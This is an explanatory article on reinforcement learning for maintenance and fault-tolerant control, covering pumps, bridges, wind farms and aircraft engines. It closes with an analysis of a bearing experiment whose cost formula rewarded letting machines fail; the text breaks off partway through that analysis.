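# Reinforcement learning for fault handling in engineered systems, and its safety

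## Faults, repair decisions and the basics of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Engineers have tried using it to decide when to repair a machine that is starting to go wrong and how to run it until then. The machines include wind turbines, pumps, aircraft, drones and power grids. Maintenance planners and control engineers made both decisions long before learning methods were available, and much of their vocabulary carries over to reinforcement learning.

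### One fault, from first signs to response

Engineers distinguish faults from failures. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control, defines a fault as an "unpermitted deviation" of some property of a system from its normal condition, and a failure as a permanent loss of the ability to do a required job. *A Survey on Active Fault-Tolerant Control Systems* (2020) adds that a controller can work around a fault, but a failed component has to come out of service, and only a spare can take over its job.

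A wearing pump bearing illustrates the difference between a fault and a failure. A centrifugal pump moves water with a spinning impeller, and bearings support the impeller's shaft. *Monitoring and Predictive Maintenance of Centrifugal Pumps Based on Smart Sensors* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes how bearing wear usually progresses. Poor lubrication or overload causes the metal to pit and flake, and the pump begins to vibrate. As the wear deepens, the bearing often heats up. At this stage the pump has a fault but still delivers water. If the bearing seizes and the shaft stops, the pump has failed.

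The first step is detection, which means establishing that a fault is present. The simplest detector is an alarm that sounds when total vibration passes a set level. Diagnosis comes next and settles what kind of fault it is, where it sits and how large it is. For bearings, geometry helps. Each ball or roller strikes a damaged spot on the outer ring as it passes, so the strikes come at a predictable rate, which *A Deep Learning Method for Bearing Cross-Domain Fault Diagnostics* (2024) gives as

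$$f_o = \frac{z}{2}\, f_r \left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\cos\varphi\right)$$

Here $z$ is the number of balls, $f_r$ the shaft's turns per second, $d$ the ball diameter, $D$ the diameter of the circle on which the balls travel, and $\varphi$ the angle at which they touch the ring. For damage on the inner ring, the minus sign becomes a plus. For a shaft turning 50 times a second on nine balls, with $d/D = 0.2$ and $\varphi = 0$, outer-ring damage produces 180 strikes a second and inner-ring damage produces 270.

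These rates do not show up directly in an ordinary vibration spectrum because each strike makes the surrounding metal ring at a much higher frequency. *Fault Diagnosis of Rotating Machinery Using Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes the standard remedy, envelope analysis. The analyst keeps only the high-frequency band (300 to 2,000 Hz in that work), traces how its amplitude rises and falls, and looks for the strike rate in that envelope.

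Chen and colleagues tested automatic diagnosis on a 22-kilowatt pump fitted with artificially worn bearings. With wired sensors, the system classified every bearing test correctly and was about 86% to 97% accurate on the other four kinds of fault. The worn bearings were easier to diagnose than bearings in the early stages of natural wear, which give a fainter signal, because the wear patches were 1 mm deep and up to 15 mm long.

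Once the operator knows that the bearing is wearing, they can repair it or change how the pump runs. The US Department of Energy's *Improving Pumping System Performance* (2014) points out that repair is easy to arrange where several pumps work side by side, because a crew can fix one while the others keep the water flowing. Where there is no spare, slowing the pump gives the operator more time. According to Budris's *Operating Pumps at Slower Speeds Increases Reliability* (2008), a bearing's fatigue life is inversely proportional to shaft speed and to the cube of the load, and the load falls with the square of the speed. Life is therefore proportional to speed to the power of minus seven. A pump running 10% slower would get about twice the bearing life but produce roughly 19% less pressure. The rule assumes proper lubrication and describes fatigue in a sound bearing, so for one that already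 has pits, it is a better guide to whether slowing down helps than to how much.

### Maintenance regimes and fault-tolerant control

Four regimes cover most repair decisions. Under corrective maintenance, the crew runs the pump until the bearing fails and then replaces it. Under scheduled maintenance, the crew replaces the bearing after a fixed number of months or running hours, whatever its state. Under condition-based maintenance, the crew acts when vibration or temperature measurements show that the bearing needs it. Under predictive maintenance, the crew acts on a forecast, usually an estimate of remaining useful life, which is the time left before the component fails. Usage varies, and *Maintenance Approaches*, a guide from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), classes all maintenance based on measured condition as "predictive".

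PNNL illustrates the difference with engine oil. Most drivers follow a schedule and change it every 3,000 to 5,000 miles, but a driver who had the oil analysed might safely go 10,000. The guide estimates that scheduled maintenance saves an average of 12% to 18% over purely corrective maintenance, but it also lists drawbacks, including unneeded work and accidental damage during that work. New parts also fail more often early in use, frequently because they were installed badly, so replacing a healthy bearing carries some risk.

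Fault-tolerant control changes how a machine runs after a fault so that it stays stable and useful. *Comparison of Model Predictive and Reinforcement Learning Methods for Fault Tolerant Control* (2020) describes the aim as "graceful degradation", meaning that the system keeps operating, though it may perform below its best.

Passive fault-tolerant control uses one fixed controller, which engineers design in advance to withstand a chosen set of faults. It is simple and loses no time on diagnosis. But according to the survey of active fault-tolerant control, the passive approach may not withstand faults outside the chosen set, often depends on costly duplicate hardware, and responds more slowly even when there is no fault, because its design is conservative.

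Active fault-tolerant control changes the controller once a fault appears. A detection unit finds and measures the fault, a supervisor decides what to change, and the altered controller takes over. This depends on an accurate diagnosis, because a false alarm makes the system compensate for a fault that does not exist, which can cause instability. These steps must also finish before the system becomes unrecoverable. A pump bearing usually wears slowly enough for a person to take part in the decision, but a drone that loses a propeller leaves no time for that. Some designs also use a passive controller to hold the system steady until the diagnosis is reliable.

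### The pump as a Markov decision process

To apply reinforcement learning, engineers first write the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of decisions made step by step. At each step the system has a state, here the condition of the bearing, and the agent picks an action, such as running at full speed, running slowly or replacing the bearing. The state and action determine the probability of each possible next state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that control engineers call the environment the plant and the agent the controller, and that they minimise costs instead of maximising rewards. In practice sensors measure vibration rather than wear, and a partially observable MDP covers cases like this, where the agent cannot observe the state directly.

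The designer writes the reward. The basic formula in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Condition-Based Maintenance of Multi-Pump Equipment* (Yasuno, 2026) subtracts maintenance costs, operating costs and a weighted probability of failure, then adds a bonus for efficient running. The designer also has to choose the weight on failure, because the mathematics does not determine it.

The agent's goal is to maximise the expected return, the sum of all future rewards after discounting:

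$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks each reward a little more for every step it lies in the future. It can look like a technicality, but it can decide what happens to the pump. Take an invented example with one decision a week:

- A pump with a sound bearing runs at full speed, earns 10 a week and has a 5% chance of becoming worn.
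- A worn pump also earns 10 at full speed, with a 20% chance of seizing that week. At reduced speed it earns 8, with a 5% chance of seizing.
- Planned replacement costs 30 and takes the week. A seizure costs 200 the week after. Either way the pump then starts again with a sound bearing.

The table gives the expected return for a worn pump from each action this week, with the best available choices in every later week.

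| Discount factor | Full speed | Reduced speed | Replace | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | −30 | Full speed |
| 0.5 | −6.6 | 6.2 | −20.3 | Reduced speed |
| 0.99 | 742 | 765 | 773 | Replace |

The machine and the prices are the same in every row. According to Murphy, an agent with a discount factor of $\gamma = 1 - 1/T$ behaves as if it expected to last about $T$ steps. With a factor of 0.5, the agent plans about two weeks ahead, which is too short a time for a new bearing to pay for itself. With a factor of 0.99, it plans about a hundred weeks ahead.

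### How the agent learns

The numbers in the table are Q-values: $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well from then on. Working them out took the exact odds of wear and seizure, which a real operator seldom has. Q-learning estimates them from experience. The agent starts with arbitrary values, acts, observes the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and corrects its estimate:

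$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Suppose the agent values running a worn pump at full speed at 5, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, and the pump seizes. The agent earned 10 that week but values the failed state at −190, so the updated target is $10 - 95 = -85$ and the estimate drops from 5 to −4. The agent also picks an action at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$, to learn about actions it does not currently favour. This is called epsilon-greedy exploration.

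Jha, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Health Aware Control Strategy*, applied this to a simulated electric motor with a wearing shaft. At full voltage, the wear reached its limit after about 3.4 seconds of simulated time. They set a target of 9 seconds and penalised the agent heavily whenever the predicted remaining life deviated from that plan. After about 1,500 practice runs, the agent had learned a voltage pattern that made the shaft last roughly 9 seconds. The test was easy because wear followed a known straight-line law and every run started from the same point. Even so, the table of Q-values needed 2.5 million entries, covering 125,000 states and 20 voltage levels.

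Such tables soon become unworkable, so the deep Q-network (DQN) replaces them with a neural network that takes in the state and estimates a Q-value for each action. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih and colleagues (2013) stored the agent's past experiences and trained the network on random samples of them, a technique they called experience replay. Later versions steady the training by using a second, slowly changing copy of the network to supply the target values. DQN suits problems with a small set of actions, such as "service now" or "wait".

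Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy network puts out a probability for each action, the agent acts for a while, and the algorithm then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the rest. One overlarge adjustment can wreck a policy that was working. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limits the damage by maximising the average of

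$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-c,\, 1+c)\,A\right)$$

where $A$, the advantage, measures how much better the action did than expected, and $\rho$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With $c = 0.2$, making a good action more than 20% likelier in a single update earns nothing extra, so the algorithm has no incentive to go further.

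Actor-critic methods learn to estimate the expected return, so they can judge whether an action turned out better than expected. One network, the actor, chooses actions, and a second, the critic, estimates the return. *Reinforcement Learning* (Buffet, Pietquin and Weng, 2020) describes how the critic's estimates guide the actor's improvement. PPO normally uses a critic too. Other actor-critic methods, such as deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and soft actor-critic (SAC), handle actions on a continuous scale, such as an exact motor speed.

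### Why engineers turned to learning

The oldest maintenance rule is a threshold, such as replacing a bearing when its vibration passes a fixed level. This rule is easy to audit, but it ignores whether a crew is free or a neighbouring pump is also about to fail. Dynamic programming can account for such factors. It solves an MDP by calculating the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow, but it needs the probabilities of moving between them. It also gets harder to use as systems grow. Ten pumps with four possible conditions each have over a million joint states, and each additional pump quadruples that number. AlphaGalileo's *How MDPs are redefining condition-based maintenance* (2025), a summary of a research review, lists further complications in real plants, including shared loads and cascading failures. Planners used approximations, such as grouping similar states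 or splitting the problem into pieces.

For control, engineers used model predictive control, which simulates possible plans over a short period with a mathematical model, applies the first action of the best one and then plans again. They also used adaptive control, which retunes the controller's settings as the machine's measured behaviour drifts. Model predictive control needs a model that still describes the machine after the fault, and adaptive control usually works within a structure that the designer set beforehand. *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly argues that many conventional drone controllers rely on equations simplified by assuming nearly steady flight, and may perform poorly once a propeller is lost.

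Jha and colleagues observe that equations for how remaining life changes are rarely available, but Q-learning can work without them. A neural network can also take in far more sensor readings and component states than a table can hold. These methods are less promising for faults that nobody modelled. Borsotti, Jiang and Negenborn (2026), in *Review of deep reinforcement learning for offshore wind farm maintenance planning*, note that current algorithms often need millions of interactions to train. In practice, this means training in a simulator, which contains only the faults that someone put into it. A policy may cope with other faults, but its training gives no assurance that it will.

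Learning this way raises three safety problems. First, the agent may try an action that breaks the machine. Engineers can add a safety filter that checks each action before it reaches the machine. Second, a badly written reward can make the wrong behaviour score best. Constrained MDPs address this by setting a separate limit on harm. Third, a neural network policy may go into service before anyone has verified what it will do when a part fails.

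## Learning when to inspect, repair or replace

In the pump example, the agent knew each week whether the bearing was worn. Real operators seldom know this for certain. The damage may be inside a sealed housing or at the top of a tower, and the inspections that could reveal it cost money and are sometimes wrong. Planning maintenance therefore means deciding when to inspect as well as when to repair.

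### Acting on a belief

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds observations to an ordinary MDP. In maintenance, the hidden state is the true condition of each component. The usual actions are to do nothing, inspect, repair or replace. A transition model $T$ gives the probability that a component deteriorates, or recovers after a repair. An observation model $O$ gives the probability of each inspection result given the component's true condition. The costs cover inspections, repairs, shutdowns and failures.

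Since the agent cannot see the state, it acts on a belief, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the possible states. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, give the standard formula for updating a belief $b$ after action $a$ and observation $o$:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b, a)}$$

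The denominator is the overall probability of that observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. *Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference* (Arcieri, Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 2025) splits the calculation into two steps. The sum predicts how the component has aged since the last update, and the inspection result then corrects the prediction.

Suppose a part is worn with probability 0.20. A good part wears with probability 0.10 a month, and a worn part stays worn until someone repairs it. An inspection catches wear 80% of the time and gives a false alarm on 10% of good parts. After a month, before any inspection, the probability of wear is

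$$0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.10 = 0.28$$

If the inspection then raises an alarm, the belief becomes

$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.28}{0.80 \times 0.28 + 0.10 \times 0.72} = \frac{0.224}{0.296} \approx 0.76$$

If the result is clear, it becomes

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.28}{0.20 \times 0.28 + 0.90 \times 0.72} = \frac{0.056}{0.704} \approx 0.08$$

Even after an alarm, there is about one chance in four that the part is sound.

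Suppose, with invented prices, that replacing the part costs 30 and leaving a worn part in service costs 80 on average. Without an inspection, leaving the part alone has an expected cost of $0.28 \times 80 = 22.4$, which is less than 30, so the operator leaves it. With an inspection, the operator replaces the part after an alarm and leaves it after a clear result, which costs $0.296 \times 30 + 0.056 \times 80 \approx 13.4$ on average. The inspection is therefore worth buying if it costs less than about 9. For a part that is worn with probability 0.01, the same inspection is worth nothing, because even an alarm would raise the probability of wear only to about 0.07 and the operator would still leave the part in place.

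Engineers call this quantity the value of information. It explains why a good policy rarely inspects on a fixed schedule and instead inspects when the result could change the next decision. The calculation above covers only one step ahead, whereas a POMDP policy must also account for the value of today's inspection in later months.

### Why exact solutions run out

A belief can take any value between 0 and 1, so no table can list them all. Exact algorithms instead build the value function from flat pieces, each corresponding to one plan, such as "inspect now, and repair next month if there is an alarm". The number of pieces quickly becomes unmanageable, and *Convex Is Back* (Koutas, Hettegger and colleagues, 2025) describes the growth in complexity as "super-exponential".

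Point-based solvers such as SARSOP save computation by working only on beliefs that are likely to arise under good decisions. They also calculate upper and lower bounds on the best achievable result, so the user knows how much room for improvement is left. But they work only for small systems. In tests by Bhustali and colleagues, the largest system SARSOP could handle had four components with three conditions each, or 81 joint states.

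Real structures are far larger, and each extra component multiplies the number of joint states and joint actions. Andriotis and Papakonstantinou (2018), in *Managing engineering systems with large state and action spaces*, point out that a system of 20 components, each with five conditions and five actions, has nearly $10^{14}$ joint states and as many joint actions. A deep network can handle the states by taking one belief per component as input. The actions are harder because a DQN needs a separate output for each joint action, and no computer can train a network with $10^{14}$ outputs.

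Andriotis and Papakonstantinou's answer was an actor-critic method called deep centralised multi-agent actor-critic (DCMAC). It gives each component its own small set of outputs and multiplies the resulting probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid b) = \prod_{i} \pi_i(a_i \mid b)$$

Here $b$ is the belief about the whole system and $a_i$ is the action for component $i$. For five components with 3, 4, 3, 5 and 3 options, the network needs 18 outputs instead of 540. A single critic still estimates the cost of the whole system, so the training signal for each repair reflects its effect on that system. The belief updates need a wear model for each component but no model of the whole system.

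### Bridges and other structures, 2018 to 2020

Much of the later work followed the approach of early studies of ageing structures. Andriotis and Papakonstantinou first tested DCMAC on a five-component system small enough to solve exactly. DCMAC came within 5% of the lowest possible cost and chose the same actions as the exact solution about 99% of the time. DQN, which could still handle the 32 joint actions, matched the exact solution about 96% of the time.

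They then simulated a steel truss bridge over 70 years. Corrosion thinned its 25 separately maintained members, and inspections identified the true level of metal loss 90% of the time. Each year the agent decided whether to inspect the bridge and, for each member, whether to do nothing, repaint it, repaint and strengthen it, or replace it. There are more than $2 \times 10^{15}$ ways to combine these choices, but DCMAC's arrangement needs only 102 network outputs.

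For comparison, the researchers tested four rules that inspected the bridge every 2, 5, 10 or 15 years. Each rule repaired or replaced a member once its estimated metal loss passed a threshold, and the researchers tuned the thresholds for each inspection interval. The ten-year rule came closest to the best learned policy, costing 5.8% more, while the most expensive rule cost 22.3% more. In one simulated lifetime, the learned policy inspected the bridge in years 16, 28, 40, 47 and 53, mainly when uncertainty about its condition had built up. Training settled after about 25,000 simulated lifetimes, or 1.75 million years of bridge operation.

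Their follow-up, *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information* (2020), used a ten-component network that fails when no working path connects its two ends. Over 50 years, the best of seven rules cost about 42% more than the learned policy. That rule inspected whenever the estimated probability of system failure passed a threshold and gave priority to the components most likely to fail. The learned policy spent more on inspections than the three best rules, but saved more than the difference by lowering the risk of failure. When the researchers capped spending over each five-year period, which turns the problem into a constrained MDP, the agent cut back on inspections to keep money for replacements.

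### One agent per component

DCMAC feeds the condition of the whole system into one network, so the input grows with each added component. Other multi-agent methods give each component its own agent, which observes only that component. These agents often share information during training, usually through a central critic, and then act independently.

Nguyen and colleagues (2022), whose work is reviewed by Borsotti and colleagues, trained agents to maintain a 13-component system. The learned policy cost 20% less than a traditional threshold policy. The agents learned on their own to service other components when one was already down for repair. Planners call this opportunistic maintenance and normally write it into the rules by hand.

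Agents that act alone can get in each other's way, and a comparison with a rule does not reveal how much this costs. Bhustali and colleagues measured it by using systems small enough for SARSOP to solve almost perfectly. They defined the price of decentralisation as

$$\Delta = \frac{C_{\text{dec}} - C^*}{C^*} \times 100\%$$

where $C_{\text{dec}}$ is the expected cost under the decentralised policy and $C^*$ is the cost under the best centralised one.

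The researchers' system had four components, each undamaged, badly damaged or failed. Each agent could do nothing, inspect or repair. The researchers varied the redundancy from a series system, which needs all four components, to a parallel system, which needs only one. The loss from decentralisation, averaged over the decentralised algorithms, was 0.3% in the series system and 10.3% in the parallel system.

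The table compares three kinds of policy by how much more they cost than the near-optimal policy. The learned policies are the best of ten training runs. The single agent is a variant of DQN that chooses actions for all four components at once. The rule is to inspect at a fixed interval and repair when damage exceeds a set level. The researchers tried every setting in a wide range to find the best.

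| Components that must work | Single agent | Best policy with agents acting alone | Optimised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0.4% | 0% | 22% |
| 3 of 4 | 2.9% | 1.7% | 18% |
| 2 of 4 | 2.2% | 4.1% | 15% |
| 1 of 4 | 0.8% | 6.3% | 39% |

Redundancy causes problems because whether a repair is worthwhile depends on what the other agents do. Bhustali and colleagues prove this for methods that give each agent its own scores and add them up. In their example, with numbers added here for illustration, two pumps have failed and either one would be enough. Repairing the first costs 10, repairing the second costs 20, and having neither working costs 100, so the best plan is to repair only the first.

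If the first agent repairs its pump, the total cost is 10 or 30, depending on what the second agent does, which averages 20. If it waits, the cost is 100 or 20, which averages 60, so it repairs. The second agent also repairs, because its average is 25 for repairing and 55 for waiting. Together they spend 30, when repairing only the first pump would have cost 10. In a series system both pumps have to work, so averaging over the other agent's actions in this way leads to the right decision.

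Sharing information does not fully solve the problem. DCMAC receives the belief about every component but chooses each component's action independently. Its best run in the parallel system cost 6.8% more than the near-optimal policy.

The policies also differed. In the parallel system, the near-optimal policy maintained two components, inspected them to keep the beliefs about them up to date, and let the other two fail. The best policy with agents acting alone maintained the same two components but never inspected them. It amounted to scheduled maintenance, repairing each of the two every five steps, although neither agent had a clock. Without inspections, the belief follows the same path after every repair, so it reaches the point that triggers the next repair after the same number of steps.

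These losses from decentralised control apply to systems of four components. Bhustali and colleagues leave open how large the loss is in systems too big for SARSOP, which most need decentralised control.

### Wind farms and aircraft engines

A wind farm operator also has to plan around weather, travel and a limited number of crews. In *Deep reinforcement learning based on proximal policy optimization*, Pinciroli, Baraldi and colleagues (2021) trained a single agent to dispatch several crews around a simulated farm of 50 turbines. Its policy outperformed the strategies it was compared with, however many crews were available.

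Borsotti and colleagues report that the agent received the predicted remaining useful life of the turbines and a forecast of power production for the coming days. Its reward at each step was the revenue from energy minus the cost of operation and maintenance. The simulator included travel times and repair durations. To shorten training, the agent began by imitating a hand-written rule. The competing strategies were corrective maintenance, scheduled maintenance and a predictive rule that acted when remaining life fell below a threshold. Unlike the threshold rule, which does not account for the weather, the agent learned to book repairs for periods of low wind, when stopping a turbine loses less revenue.

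*Deep reinforcement learning for cost-optimal condition-based maintenance policy* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies individual components of offshore turbines. According to the review, the agent could vary both the time between inspections and the damage level that triggers a repair. Its expected life-cycle cost was €23,200, 23% less than the €30,100 for the best rule with a fixed interval and threshold. PPO did better than DQN here. *An autonomous decision making agent for offshore wind turbine blades* (Contreras and Kolios, 2024) addresses erosion along the leading edge of the blades and reports expected costs 12% to 21% below those of condition-based policies.

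Lee and Mitici (2023) used a neural network to estimate the remaining life of aircraft engines from sensor data, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. A reinforcement learning agent then used this information to schedule replacements. Later accounts disagree about the main result. Borsotti and colleagues describe a 95.6% reduction in unplanned downtime and maintenance cost, whereas Chen and Liu (2025), in *Sequential Multi-objective Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Approach for Predictive Maintenance*, report that the method prevented 95.6% of unscheduled maintenance and reduced total cost. Chen and Liu's version is more plausible because an operator who avoids an unplanned replacement still has to pay for a planned one.

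Chen and Liu also object that most such methods check the engine after every operating cycle, which is wasteful while it is nearly new. They used two agents, one to decide whether to replace the engine now and the other to decide how long to wait before the next check. Both receive the estimated probability that the engine will fail within the next few cycles, which serves the same purpose as a belief. Compared with existing methods, theirs left at least 15% less unused life in the engines at replacement, with no unscheduled replacements, and made the time between inspections nearly 10% longer. The engine data came from C-MAPSS, a NASA simulator.

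### How much the savings depend on the comparison

These percentages depend on how good the competing policies are. In one of Andriotis and Papakonstantinou's early tests, on a ten-component system, the best rule cost 14% more than the learned policy when inspections were perfect and 51% more when they were right only 70% of the time. But the researchers had tuned the rules for perfect inspections, and the rules used only the latest reading, while the learned policy used a belief that combined all the readings so far. Some of the 51% therefore comes from keeping a belief, which a simple rule could also do. In the bridge study, the rules did use beliefs, and the best of them cost only 5.8% more. The two systems differ in other ways too, so this comparison is suggestive but not conclusive.

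The form of a rule can also limit its performance, even with careful tuning. The rule in the study by Bhustali and colleagues prioritised inspecting the components most likely to fail. It could not permanently abandon two components, as the near-optimal policy did in the parallel system, and this probably explains much of the 39% gap between them. In that system, the best policy with agents acting alone cost 24% less than the rule. A study that used only the rule as a baseline would have reported this saving but missed the remaining 6.3% gap to the near-optimal policy.

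A planner that looks ahead using a model would be a harder benchmark to beat than a rule, but Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat (2026), in *Planning or Learning*, a study of bearing maintenance, note that direct comparisons under identical conditions remain limited. In *Dynamic Repair and Maintenance of Heterogeneous Machines Dispersed on a Network*, Tian and Shone (2026) combine lookahead planning with a rule for a single repairer who travels between machines at different sites. Their method starts from a good hand-designed rule and simulates what would happen if the repairer departed from it once and then returned to it. If the simulations do not identify a best action with enough confidence, the repairer follows the rule, which limits the harm a poor estimate can do.

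Many studies also simplify the repairs. Borsotti and colleagues found that most of the wind studies let the agent choose only between maintaining a component and leaving it alone. According to industry data in their review, major repairs account for about 70% of turbine downtime, minor repairs for 17%, and simple resets for the rest. An agent limited to these two choices cannot learn that a cheap partial repair would keep a gearbox running through the winter.

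Partial repairs do not always save money. The review describes a gearbox study by Aafif and colleagues (2022) that compared two strategies. One cooled an overheating gearbox and eventually renewed it, and the other made several partial repairs before renewal. Either could be cheaper, depending on the gearbox's reliability and the costs of lost production and repair. The structural studies were ahead of the wind studies in modelling partial repairs, since the bridge agent could choose among three levels of intervention.

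The wear model is harder to check. The 2020 structural study assumed that the agent knew the correct deterioration probabilities. Arcieri and colleagues observe that such models are often unavailable and that engineers have to infer them from data. Errors in the model make the agent's belief about the part's condition wrong too. In the example at the start of this section, a new part that nobody inspects for six months has a 47% chance of being worn if the monthly wear rate is 0.10, and a 74% chance if the rate is 0.20. A planner that assumed the lower rate when the higher one was correct would wait too long, and the mistake would not be apparent from its records until inspections or failures revealed it.

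Researchers usually train and test a policy in the same simulator, so a faulty wear model does not show up in the results. It may also inflate the learned policy's results, because the policy has had millions of steps to adapt to the simulator's quirks, while a rule with two or three settings can adapt much less. Other simplifications can have the same effect. Borsotti and colleagues cite a 2025 scheduling study by Lee and colleagues as an example. The agent learned to account for the slower, turbulent air behind each turbine, and power generation rose by 11.1% over the baseline schedule. But the simulator modelled that airflow coarsely, gave every job a fixed duration and left out limits on vessels and access, which often determine whether an offshore crew can go out.

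### From simulation to the field

All the studies that Borsotti and colleagues reviewed relied on simulated environments. Their search found 54 papers published up to 2025. In April 2026, they wrote that nobody had yet reported running a trained agent in a live wind farm. They found that researchers in aviation and manufacturing had tested some maintenance agents on recorded data without putting them in charge of real equipment.

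Evidence from other industries is similarly limited. *Health state prediction with reinforcement learning for predictive maintenance* (Aglogallos, Bousdekis and colleagues, 2026) describes many learned approaches to predictive maintenance as still at the proof-of-concept stage, often using synthetic data or simplified simulators. The paper's experiment used real sensor data from a milling machine, but the agent only estimated tool wear and made no decisions about repairs.

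*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) covers field use more widely, leaving aside games, robotics and the training of language models. It concludes that field applications are rare and that few are adequately documented. Its cases come from areas such as pricing, inventory management, dispatch and building control, and maintenance is not among the areas it lists. The survey discusses a model of engine replacement but does not count it as a field application. In a real deployment, the policy's own decisions determine which conditions the engines reach. Recorded data are also limited, because they show how machines aged under the old maintenance policy and cannot show what would have happened under a new one.

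A learned controller can outperform a conventional rule in simulation but do worse on the real system, as a trial in a neighbouring field found. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) compared the two, first in a calibrated simulation and then in the real energy system. Over 90 simulated days, the learned controller cost less than the rule, at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour against 8.8. Over three days of real operation, it cost slightly more, at 8.6 cents against 8.3. It was also much worse at maintaining a secure supply, scoring 3.5 degrees against the rule's 1.1 on a temperature measure where lower is better.

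The test lasted only three days, and the agent was controlling energy flows rather than planning repairs. A fair trial of a maintenance policy would take much longer, because energy costs show up within hours but a sound turbine component may run for years before it fails. An operator would need a large fleet or a long trial to find out whether a new policy had prevented any failures.

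## Reward functions that make failure cheap

An agent learns to maximise its reward as written, even if the designer left out something important. In a 2026 experiment at Hitachi, the lowest-cost learned policy usually let every machine fail. The researchers attributed this to discounting, which gives distant failures little weight, but most of the result has a simpler cause, which is that their cost formula assigns no cost to keeping a failed machine.

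### Six bearings and one crew

Lee and colleagues simulated six bearings that run side by side and share one repair crew. Each follows the vibration record of a real bearing that ran until it failed. A step represents ten seconds. Without service the bearings last 515, 797, 871, 911, 1,637 and 2,803 steps, and an episode lasts 8,000 steps. The crew can service one bearing per step, which makes it as good as new, but cannot revive one that has already failed. The cost of an episode is

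$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{8000}\left[N_{\text{run}}(t) + 25\,m(t) + c_f\,N_{\text{fail}}(t)\right]$$

Here $N_{\text{run}}$ is the number of bearings running, $m$ is 1 if the crew services a bearing in that step and 0 otherwise, and $N_{\text{fail}}$ is the number of bearings that fail in that step. The researchers varied the failure penalty $c_f$ from 100 to 10,000.

They compared four ways of making the decisions. A threshold rule services the bearing closest to failure whenever any bearing has less than a quarter of its life left. A planner searches the next 20 steps for the cheapest sequence of actions and treats any failure as infinitely expensive, so the size of the penalty doesn't affect its choices. The other two are DQN and PPO agents, which use the negative of the cost as their reward and a discount factor of 0.99.

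The researchers also tried two ways of making the agents more careful. The first multiplied the failure penalty by ten during training but kept the original penalty when scoring the agents. The second was an action mask that removed the option of doing nothing while any working bearing had less than a quarter of its life left.

The table gives the average cost of an episode, with the average number of failures in brackets.

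| Method | Penalty 100 | Penalty 500 | Penalty 1,000 | Penalty 5,000 | Penalty 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | 231,336 (0) | 231,336 (0) | 231,336 (0) | 231,336 (0) | 231,336 (0) |
| Planner | 49,176 (0) | 49,176 (0) | 49,176 (0) | 49,176 (0) | 49,176 (0) |
| DQN | 8,134 (6.0) | 10,534 (6.0) | 13,534 (6.0) | 37,534 (6.0) | 66,856 (5.7) |
| PPO | 15,918 (5.2) | 32,973 (3.4) | 25,330 (5.1) | 47,427 (2.6) | 54,780 (1.2) |
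| DQN, training penalty × 10 | 8,134 (6.0) | 10,534 (6.0) | 13,534 (6.0) | 37,534 (6.0) | 65,744 (4.7) |
| PPO, training penalty × 10 | 20,710 (5.1) | 30,087 (4.1) | 28,033 (3.9) | 47,048 (2.2) | 55,429 (1.5) |
| DQN with mask | 33,703 (5.0) | 35,703 (5.0) | 40,928 (5.0) | 58,577 (4.7) | 83,458 (4.3) |
| PPO with mask | 56,810 (2.0) | 56,979 (2.2) | 54,924 (2.3) | 58,846 (0.0) | 73,921 (1.1) |

DQN let all six bearings fail at every penalty up to 5,000. Raising the training penalty hardly changed this. The mask prevented more failures, especially with PPO, but usually at a much higher cost. The methods ranked in much the same order in a second version of the experiment, where each service gave a bearing a new random lifetime.

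The planner had a perfect record, but it needed about 90 minutes of computing per episode. The trained agents needed about ten seconds per episode, after 40 to 68 minutes of training.

### The explanation from discounting

Lee and colleagues suggest that the agents' planning horizon was too short. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent plans over roughly 100 steps, but even the shortest-lived bearing lasts 515. At the start of the episode, a penalty of 10,000 at step 515 is weighted by $0.99^{515} \approx 0.006$, so it counts as less than 60. If so, preventing a distant failure adds too little to the expected return to justify a service now.

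The researchers call this "a plausible heuristic explanation rather than a formal proof". They list other possible causes, including the exploration schedule, the scale of the rewards and errors in the neural network's estimates. DQN still let nearly all the bearings fail when they retrained it with a discount factor of 0.999, which extends its horizon to about 1,000 steps. Each setting had only three training runs, and every method received accurate information about the bearings' remaining life, which a real operator would not have.

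The problem with the explanation is that the agent can wait to decide until the bearing is about to fail, instead of deciding 515 steps in advance. By then the penalty is only one step away, and discounting reduces it by about 1%.

### What the cost formula makes cheapest

The calculations that follow are not in the paper, but they use only its published figures. The six lifetimes add up to 7,534 steps. A policy that never services anything therefore pays 7,534 in running costs and six failure penalties:

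$$7{,}534 + 6c_f$$

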